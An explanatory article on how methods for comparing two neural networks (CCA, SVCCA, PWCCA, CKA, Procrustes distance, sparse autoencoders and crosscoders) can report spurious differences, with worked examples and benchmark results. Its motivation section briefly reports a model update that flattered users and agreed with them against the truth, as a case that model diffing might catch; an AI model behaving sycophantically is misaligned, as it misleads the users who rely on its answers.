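# Spurious differences produced by methods that compare two neural networks

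## What it means to compare two networks, and what a spurious difference is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are tuned by training on data. Two networks can give the same answers and still work differently inside, so researchers compare their internal activity as well as their outputs. One family of methods computes a single similarity score, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). The other breaks the activity into a large dictionary of recurring parts and lists the parts that only one network has. The best-known tool in this second family, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary from both networks at once. Both families can report a spurious difference, which is a difference that comes from the method and that the networks do not have.

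### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it as input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write this as a chain of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, in their survey of comparison measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. A layer consists of units, or neurons. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation on that input.

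To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same n inputs, such as images or stretches of text, and records the activations of one layer in each. For a layer with p units, these activations form an n × p matrix R, called the layer's representation. Row i holds the activations of all the layer's units for input i, and column j holds the activations of unit j for all the inputs. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but unit 17 in one network has no particular relationship to unit 17 in the other, and the two layers may have different numbers of units.

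### Why researchers compare networks

Much of the current interest concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns an existing model into, for example, a chat assistant. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give two reasons for studying fine-tuning by comparing the models before and after it. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also emerge at this stage, including sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them against the truth). They open with an update OpenAI released that turned out to be extremely sycophantic, and ask whether a comparison with the earlier model could have revealed this.

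The same idea extends to auditing any new model against one already in use. When a colleague changes a program, programmers usually read the "diff", the list of changed lines, instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hope that safety reviewers could do the same with models. They trace this proposal, now known as model diffing, to a team at OpenAI in 2018. A diff is only useful if its entries are real, because a false entry leads the reviewer to investigate a change that never happened.

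An older question is whether separate training runs arrive at the same internal solution. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. The copies had almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the most strongly correlated unit in another. In the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to near 0.3 for the worst. The researchers concluded from this that the networks share a core of features and that some rarer features appear in only one network. If independently trained models do settle on the same representations, findings about one model carry over more readily to others, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

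### One function, many representations

A small network can show how a comparison goes wrong. Network A takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is the first activation plus twice the second. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match. Network C rotates the pair of activations by 45 degrees and rotates the output weights the same way.

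| Input (x₁, x₂) | Units of A | Units of B (swapped) | Units of C (rotated) | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.41, −1.41 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2.12, 2.12 | 6 |
| (5, 4) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function on every input. Yet if a researcher correlates the first unit of A with the first unit of B, and the second with the second, both correlations are −0.87, as if the two networks did nearly opposite things. Comparing A with C in the same way is even more misleading. The second units correlate at 0.98 and the first units at −0.50, which makes one unit look shared and the other new.

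Let h be a row of activations, w the output weights, and Q an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a reordering. Since QQᵀ is the identity, (hQ)(Qᵀw) = hw, and the next layer receives the same input as before. Reordering is possible in any ordinary hidden layer, and a layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million orderings. A general rotation is possible only where no nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU unit, whose output is never negative, could not produce the −1.41 in the table.

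Transformers, the design behind current language models, have such a place in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate this vector throughout a transformer and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's output. The proof works because the normalisation step between layers divides the vector by its length, which rotation does not change. Stored models also have a scaling factor for each coordinate, which one must first fold into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that even without that step one can reorder the coordinates and flip their signs without changing the output. In his tests, the effects of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour)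 stayed the same to within one ten-thousandth, but the lists of the top ten coordinates before and after shared no entries.

The usual remedy is a measure that is unaffected by such changes. Reordering and rotation preserve the distances between rows, so the first two inputs in the table are 3.61 apart in A, B and C. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues say that a researcher must first decide which transformations leave a representation equivalent for the purpose at hand, and then use a measure that is invariant to those transformations and to no others.

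This does not fully solve the problem, because some changes alter the distances without changing the function. If network A gets a third unit that computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of zero, the network's output stays the same, but the distance between the representations of the first and third inputs grows from 1 to 2.24. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied such changes in networks with one hidden layer and proved that a broad class of them reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling columns of the representation. They built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. They also gave conditions, based on choosing the smallest weights that compute the function, under which the function does determine the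 geometry. A score that separates two of their networks reflects a real difference in their representations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks compute different functions.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Units are often the wrong parts to compare because many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) instead describes networks in terms of features, which are roughly properties of the input that a network represents. In this account, each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions.

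A layer with p units has room for only p mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than p features if their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was usually absent, it represented four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but the interference is small when few features are active together. That large language models work this way remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that units can respond to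 unrelated things even where features do not outnumber units.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of strengths, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), with several times as many entries as h has. Each entry is a latent. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ per latent, weighted by its strength: ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, usually with a constant vector added. Training minimises the average of

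‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Some latents end up dead, meaning they never activate on a large sample of data.

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, known as L0, small. The formula instead penalises their summed strength, L1, because training follows derivatives and the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere. L1 can be lower even when more latents are active. Two latents with strengths 3 and 4 have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7, while four latents with strength 1 each have an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 4. The penalty also pushes strengths below their proper values, even when a feature is clearly present. Barez and colleagues point out that if the directions dᵢ could grow freely, training could halve every strength and double the length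 of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Designers of single-model autoencoders therefore usually hold each direction at length one.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) contrasts measuring how far apart two models are, as a similarity score does, with finding the particular features that set them apart, which is the purpose of a dictionary. Finding features gives more detail, but the result depends on more choices. When directions overlap heavily, several different combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activations, and training isn't guaranteed to find the ones the network uses.

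### When a difference is spurious

A spurious difference is a reported difference between two networks that comes from the comparison method rather than from the networks. A reported difference should exceed the variation due to the training seed, the sample of inputs and the method's settings before anyone treats it as real.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights. Li and colleagues changed little else between their four classifiers, yet many units in one network still had no close match in another. Those units may reflect real differences between two particular networks, but they are not evidence that one training recipe differs from another. Showing that requires a larger difference between recipes than between repeated runs of the same recipe. Dictionary training also depends on a seed, so two dictionaries trained on the same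 activations with different seeds can contain different latents.

The sample matters because n is finite. The correlation between two unrelated units typically strays from zero by about 0.1 over 101 inputs and by about 0.01 over 10,001. If two unrelated units have normally distributed activations, a third of all three-input samples give a correlation at least as strong as the −0.87 found above. The kind of input also matters, since two models may respond alike to encyclopedia articles and differently to conversations.

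The settings of a comparison method include the rule for pairing units, the weight on sparsity, the size of the dictionary and the cut-off below which a latent counts as absent. Li and colleagues describe how a pairing rule can create a spurious difference. Suppose one network uses six units to cover the range of human faces and another uses five. A rule that allows each unit only one partner pairs the sixth unit with something almost unrelated, even though both networks represent faces equally well. Feature dictionaries have produced the same kind of error on a larger scale. Dumas and colleagues found that most of the latents their first crosscoder assigned only to a chat model were also present in the base model, and they traced the error to the L1 penalty.

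Chance can also make networks look alike, and it creates a spurious difference between two similarity scores when it inflates one more than the other. Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict a unit in one network from the p units of another, and reports the share of variance explained. If the networks are unrelated, the expected share over n inputs is p/(n − 1). With 101 inputs, that is 10% for a layer of 10 units and 50% for a layer of 50, so the wider layer appears five times as closely related to the target even though neither is related to it.

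Common similarity scores have the same weakness. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA and related scores rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. They correct for this with a null comparison, a run of the method where no real relation exists. They shuffle the rows of one representation, which breaks the link between the two networks' responses to each input and leaves everything else in the tables intact. The scores after shuffling show how much similarity chance alone produces at that width and sample size.

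## Similarity scores from CCA to CKA, 2017 to 2021

Pairing single units, as Li and colleagues did in 2015, can make two networks look different when they hold the same information in different mixtures of units. From 2017 researchers compared whole layers instead, at first with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s. CCA exaggerated the differences between training runs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which largely replaced CCA after 2019, avoided that error, but some changes that made a layer's activations much less useful barely affected its scores.

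### How CCA compares two layers

Let X and Y be the representations of two layers on the same n inputs, with each column centered to have mean zero. CCA computes a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then computes another pair of sums with the highest possible correlation, subject to being uncorrelated with the sums already found, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the narrower layer has columns. The simplest similarity score is the mean of these correlations, which all lie between 0 and 1.

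Because CCA can choose any weights, multiplying X by an invertible matrix or adding a constant to a column leaves the list of correlations unchanged. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, were the first to compare deep networks this way, and they wanted this property. They argued, as Klabunde and colleagues summarise it, that a following linear layer could reverse any such change without altering what the network does.

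Raghu and colleagues also saw that CCA does not measure how much a direction matters to the layer, and that many directions along which the activations hardly vary are mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore first sorts each layer's directions by how much the activations vary along them (these are the principal components) and keeps enough of the largest to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on the directions it kept and averages the correlations. Much of a layer seems dispensable. When they restricted a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to its 25 leading SVCCA directions, the classifier was almost as accurate as before.

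They used this score to compare networks midway through training with the same networks at the end. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and most later layers followed. They concluded that networks converge from the bottom up, and proposed saving computation by freezing the lower layers early.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that averaging the correlations was still a problem. They tracked the correlations through training and found that many kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that had converged best by the middle of training stayed stable, while the 100 that had converged worst kept drifting. A plain mean counts both groups equally, so it produces a spurious difference by making two networks look less alike than the parts they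 use are.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the mean with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the column of activations of unit j. An hᵢ that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets a larger weight. Since the weights are computed from X alone, swapping X and Y can change the score.

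Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained five networks on the true labels and five on a fixed random shuffling of the labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were as different from each other as from the networks trained on true labels. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern, but only PWCCA showed the networks trained on true labels becoming more alike in the last two layers, so that part of the finding depends on the measure.

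### When a layer is wider than the sample

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that invariance to every invertible linear map has a price. Let s be a score with this invariance, and let X and Y be two representations of equal width with at least as many units as inputs. Suppose also that no row of either is a weighted sum of its other rows, which is the usual situation in a wide layer. Then some invertible matrix A turns X into Y, and for any third representation Z

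s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The score cannot distinguish X from Y, whatever the two networks have learned. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, have layers with more units than the training set has images.

A case with three photographs and two units shows the effect:

| Input | Units of network A | Units of network B |
|---|---|---|
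| First cat | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Second cat | 10, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Truck | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Network A puts the two cats 1 apart and the truck about 10 away from both. Network B puts the second cat next to the truck and far from the first cat. Yet multiplying A's activations by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−10, 1) gives B's activations exactly, so every canonical correlation is 1 and CCA rates the networks as identical. (Two units are enough for three inputs here because subtracting the column means removes one dimension.)

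SVCCA narrowly avoids this error. In both networks the larger principal component accounts for 99.3% of the variance, so the 99% rule discards the smaller one and the score falls to 0.49. If the two neighbouring points were 2 apart instead of 1, the smaller component would account for almost 3% of the variance, so SVCCA would keep it and the score would rise to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also answered the argument that a later layer could undo any linear change. The network learns its weights by gradient descent, which makes progress first along the directions in which its input varies most, so the scale of a direction affects what the network learns. They found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, and hence similar distances between inputs. CCA discards this information, so it gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their largest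 components or only in their smallest.

### Linear CKA and the layer-matching test

Their alternative was centered kernel alignment. In its linear form, with the column means already subtracted, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. One gets the same number by comparing two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional.

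Linear CKA stays the same when one rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its units, multiplies the whole representation by a positive number, or adds a constant to any column. Stretching a single direction does change it, so the theorem does not apply. Linear CKA is 0.25 for the cats and the truck, but with so few inputs, part of any CKA value is due to chance. Later versions correct this bias.

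CKA differs from CCA in how it weights principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of the two representations, written as vectors over the n inputs, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variance along them. The mean squared canonical correlation sums the terms ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² with equal weight. CKA multiplies each term by λᵢμⱼ before summing, so the components with the most variance dominate.

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. Layers at the same depth ought to be alike, so a good score should be highest for those pairs.

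| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression (variance explained) | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would succeed about once in ten tries, so most of the CCA scores did no better than chance. Changing SVCCA's cut-off did not help. According to Kornblith and colleagues, earlier work, including SVCCA, had suggested that the intermediate layers of networks trained from different seeds have little in common. But with CKA, the layers corresponded almost perfectly.

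CCA worked better in transformer encoders, where all layers have the same width. There, every score found matching layers more often than chance, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. The test rests on the plausible assumption that layers at the same depth are the most alike. It also checks only the ranking, so a score can pass even if it leaves out most of what a layer contains.

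### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) addressed that second limitation in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They borrowed two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, so that it does not respond to changes that don't. They turned each score into a distance by subtracting it from 1, and added an older measure that neural network researchers had mostly overlooked.

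This was the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what mismatch is left. For two layers of equal width, the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖²_F over all orthogonal matrices Q is

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖M‖_* is the sum of the singular values of M. If one first scales both representations to unit size, the distance runs from 0 to 2. For the cats and the truck it is 0.97.

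The specificity test compared pairs of twelve-layer BERT models, an early type of transformer language model, that differed only in their training seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first, so seed noise outweighed even large differences in depth. CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance could make this distinction once the first model's layers were four or five apart.

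To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to judge whether a film review was positive. The classifier was 80% accurate with all components present, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the distance, by the same measure, between models trained from different random seeds.

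| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer that had lost more than half of its usable information about sentiment still scored as more similar to the original under CKA than a layer from another training run did. This happened because of the same weighting that had solved the seed problem. CKA works with squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate the result. For example, suppose a layer has two principal components with singular values 10 and 3, and the smaller component, which holds 8% of the variance, is deleted. CKA between the old and new layers is 0.996, so the distance is 0.4% of the full scale. The Procrustes distance is 0.084 out of 2, or 4%. Both measures ignore rotation and overall scale, but the Procrustes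 distance is ten times as sensitive to this deletion.

Ding and colleagues offered a matching explanation for CCA. Changing the random seed mainly adds noise to unimportant components, whereas layers of the same network pass those components along. A measure that weights all components too evenly will therefore give high similarity scores to layers of the same network and low scores to two networks trained from different seeds.

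These tests relied on the intuition that a change of seed is unimportant, which the researchers then checked. In each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference and checked whether representations further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means that the representations have the same order when ranked by distance as when ranked by accuracy difference.

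| What varied, and the accuracy in question | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth; question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer depth; sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed; misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds; antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
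| Both training seeds; numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Procrustes distance had the highest average and was never far behind the best measure, though it came first in only one row. The fourth row complicates the case against CCA. It covers 100 models that share their original training and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. They perform about equally on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracies range from zero to nearly 60% on sentences built to mislead models that rely on word overlap. PWCCA, the measure most affected by seeds, tracked these differences best. Some of what had looked like seed noise was therefore a real difference in behaviour, which a measure unaffected by seeds would not detect. No measure did well in the last two rows, which the researchers published as a challenge for future work.

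### What later benchmarks found

No measure has since emerged as the best. The broadest comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity follows differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models whose relations the researchers arranged in advance, for example by training some groups on correct labels and others on random ones, or by letting groups rely to different degrees on a planted clue.

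Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Jaccard similarity, which researchers had rarely used, ranked first for images. It compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks.

Small choices of procedure mattered as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes two Procrustes distances that are identical except that one first scales each representation to unit size. On BERT models trained with true or random labels, the unscaled version separated the groups well (0.86, where 1 is perfect) and the scaled version poorly (0.49). On a graph task, the scaled version did better, with a correlation of 0.63 with differences in the models' predictions, compared with −0.18 for the unscaled version. Two researchers who each tried only one version could therefore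 draw opposite conclusions.

Which measure looks best also depends on what the benchmark tests. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well measures separate 35 image models into families by design and training method. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then dividing by the spread of the similarity scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs, scored 3.95, Procrustes alignment 3.03 and a free linear fit 2.02. In a longer study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), the same group reported 3.91 for linear CKA, almost level with RSA, and recommended fusing several measures.

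This criterion suits a researcher who wants to tell model families apart, but it is less suitable for finding spurious differences. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, models from different families sometimes arrive at similar representations, and the benchmark then penalises a measure for correctly scoring them as similar.

Later work has made some progress on the challenge cases that Ding and colleagues left open. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) introduces a version of CKA that combines the input-by-input tables of several layers before comparing two networks. Its rank correlation was 0.41 on the antonym test, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance, and 0.20 on the number test, compared with 0.12 for ordinary CKA. In one of the ReSi tests, its correlation with accuracy differences was higher than ordinary CKA's for BERT (0.43 against −0.06) but lower for ResNet-18,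 an image classifier (0.17 against 0.36). The best choice of layers to combine also changed from test to test, so choosing the wrong layers is another possible source of error.

All these benchmarks judge a measure by behaviour or by assumptions about which models should be alike. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used vowels because their right arrangement relative to one another is known independently and can be computed from the resonances of the vocal tract. They scored 27 representations of speech, from trained models to random networks, by how closely each reproduced that arrangement.

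RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 networks almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of this agreement arose because the trained models were easy to distinguish from the controls, which were random or otherwise unsuitable networks. Without the controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

The choice of vowels had a larger effect than the choice of measure. In English, trained speech models beat simple sound-frequency features by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. But if two analysts each drew five vowel categories at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the advantage they were trying to measure. Merging the 28 English categories into 12, which an analyst might do because fine distinctions are unreliable, raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A strong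 model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. These figures come only from vowels, and most comparisons of networks treat each input separately instead of averaging inputs into categories. Every comparison still depends on which inputs the researcher includes, and for image networks a few dominant images can determine a CKA score.

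## How a few images shaped the comparison of wide and deep networks, 2020 to 2022

CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In 2020 three researchers at Google used it to compare image classifiers of different widths and depths. The largest networks produced a pattern that seemed to show how size changes a network. Two years later the same researchers traced the pattern to a small group of images with similar backgrounds.

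### Blocks in the heatmaps

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets, which are image classifiers with shortcuts that add the input of each small group of layers to its output. They trained networks of 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using ten random seeds for each design. They then computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within a network and plotted the scores as a heatmap, with the layers along both axes and brighter cells for higher scores.

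Small networks produced a checkerboard pattern, because activations just after a shortcut resemble one another more than they resemble the activations in between. Wide or deep networks produced a large bright square, usually in the later layers, where many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations by CKA. Nguyen and colleagues called this a block structure. It appeared in every training run of a large network, although its size and position varied. When they compared two runs of the same large design, layers outside the blocks were somewhat similar, but layers inside the blocks were highly dissimilar.

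The researchers interpreted the blocks as a sign of excess capacity. Narrower networks also developed blocks when they had less training data, so the blocks depended on the network's size relative to its training data. In small networks, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations grew steadily more accurate with depth, but inside a block their accuracy hardly improved. Deleting groups of layers from the middle of a network with a block, while keeping the shortcuts, also had little effect on accuracy. The researchers suggested that the blocks might mark redundant layers, which engineers could remove to save computation. They concluded from the comparison of seeds that the representations inside a block are unique to each model.

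One part of the study did not use CKA, so its result does not depend on how the heatmaps are interpreted. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, wide and deep networks had similar overall accuracy, but there were small, statistically significant differences on 419 of the classes. On classes of buildings and landforms, for example, the wide networks scored 74.9% and the deep ones 74.6%.

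### CKA as a sum over principal components

To find out what the layers in a block had in common, the researchers wrote CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

As before, uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components, here scaled to length one, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along them. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared cosine of the angle between uᵢ and vⱼ. It is 1 when they arrange the inputs identically and 0 when they are unrelated.

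Suppose each of two layers has one component of variance 10 and nine of variance 1. The denominator of CKA is then 10² + 9 × 1² = 109. If the layers share only the large component, CKA is 100/109 = 0.92. If they share only the other nine, CKA is 9/109 = 0.08, even though those nine hold 47% of the variance in each layer. If the large component had variance 100 instead, the two scores would be 0.999 and 0.001.

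In layers inside the blocks, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance, and a heatmap of the squared cosines between layers' first components looked much like the CKA heatmap. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and computed CKA again, the block nearly vanished. In networks without a block, the first component accounted for little of the variance, and the heatmap of squared cosines did not resemble the CKA heatmap. By 2020 they knew that a block reflected a single direction, but they did not know what that direction responded to in the images.

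### A shared background colour

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found the answer by measuring how far each test image lay along the first component. In networks with a block, most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The researchers called these images dominant datapoints. The same images dominated throughout a block, which is why CKA gave its layers high similarity scores.

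The dominant images in each network also shared a visible feature. In one training run of a 164-layer network, they had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same design, they had white ones. Networks trained on scans of lymph node tissue responded most strongly to clear pink backgrounds or to large dark spots, depending on the network.

A small calculation shows how so few images can control the score. Suppose a layer's activations on 1,000 images have variance 1 along each of ten directions. Shifting the activations for ten of the images by 30 units along one direction raises the variance along it to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 30² = 9.9, almost the same as in the example above. If the same ten images are shifted in two layers that are otherwise unrelated, CKA is about 0.74. If two networks represent 980 images identically but a different ten are shifted in each, CKA is about 0.09. These two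 cases reproduce the 2020 pattern, in which layers looked similar within a network but different between networks trained from different seeds.

To test whether the dominant images caused the blocks, the researchers recomputed the heatmaps without them. The block disappeared in all three runs of the 164-layer network that they examined when they removed the 10% of images that lay furthest along the first component. In one of those runs, removing 1% was enough. They also tried versions of CKA that compare inputs by angle or distance instead of by linear products. These versions responded differently to the dominant images, but whenever a block appeared, removing those images eliminated it.

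The large activations are a real property of the networks. The researchers filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel, and it activated the layers of the block even more strongly than the original photograph. The network that responded strongly to blue backgrounds also responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, while the network that responded strongly to white backgrounds did the opposite. Networks trained from two seeds can therefore differ in which background colour produces very large activations. But the heatmap gives little information about how either network represents all the other images, so it does not support the broader conclusion that most of what these layers represent is unique to each network. The finding that some layers are dispensable is better supported, because it is based on accuracy after those layers are deleted.

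It is less certain whether the networks agree on the remaining images. The removal test compared layers within a single network, so the evidence for networks trained from different seeds is indirect. Training methods that shrank the blocks also made these networks more similar to each other. One method applied a penalty whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of its variance. It removed the block without reducing accuracy, which went from 94.3% to 94.4% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on a similar set with 100 classes. A network evidently does not need a block to perform well. However, the penalty changes the network during training, so it cannot correct a comparison of two networks that are already trained.

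A heatmap can also look stable while the layers it compares change. One network was trained for 300 passes through the training data. Its heatmap changed little after the 20th pass, but the dominant images kept changing until much later, and representations from the first half of training differed considerably from the final ones.

Leaving out dominant images works as a control only if the researcher can identify them. No single cut-off suits every network. In samples of 128 test images, for example, one wide network had 14 dominant images and one deep network had two. If two networks have different dominant images, both sets must be left out, and the new score applies only to the remaining images. Removing the first principal component instead keeps every image but discards any other information in that component.

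Drawing a new sample of images is a weaker check. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed linear CKA between image models on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each and found stable values, so a few particular photographs probably did not determine those scores. A common type of photograph could still have dominated them, because if 1% of all images have the dominant background, every subset will contain about 100 of them.

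### Changing the score without changing the classifier

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when only some of the points move. Take a centered representation X and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a subset S of the inputs in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

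ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, and D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the variance is spread across. For a layer with one component of variance 10 and nine of variance 1, D is 361/109, or about 3.3.

Because CKA ignores a shift of the whole representation, moving every input except one is the same as moving that one input the opposite way. If there are 10,000 inputs, the one that moves is of typical length, and D is 25, the limit is 0.0005. A score that low indicates that the two representations are unrelated, although they agree on 9,999 inputs.

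Such a move doesn't necessarily change what the network does. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move, that layer's input stays the same. A move parallel to the boundary between two classes keeps every point on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it.

The formula describes very long moves, so the researchers also tested shorter ones. With two artificial clouds of 10,000 points each, moving one cloud a fairly short distance reduced CKA to below 0.2. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they moved one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly to zero, while a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only if the image moved a long way.

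They then continued training a network to match a heatmap they had chosen in advance while keeping its original outputs.

| Chosen heatmap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% |
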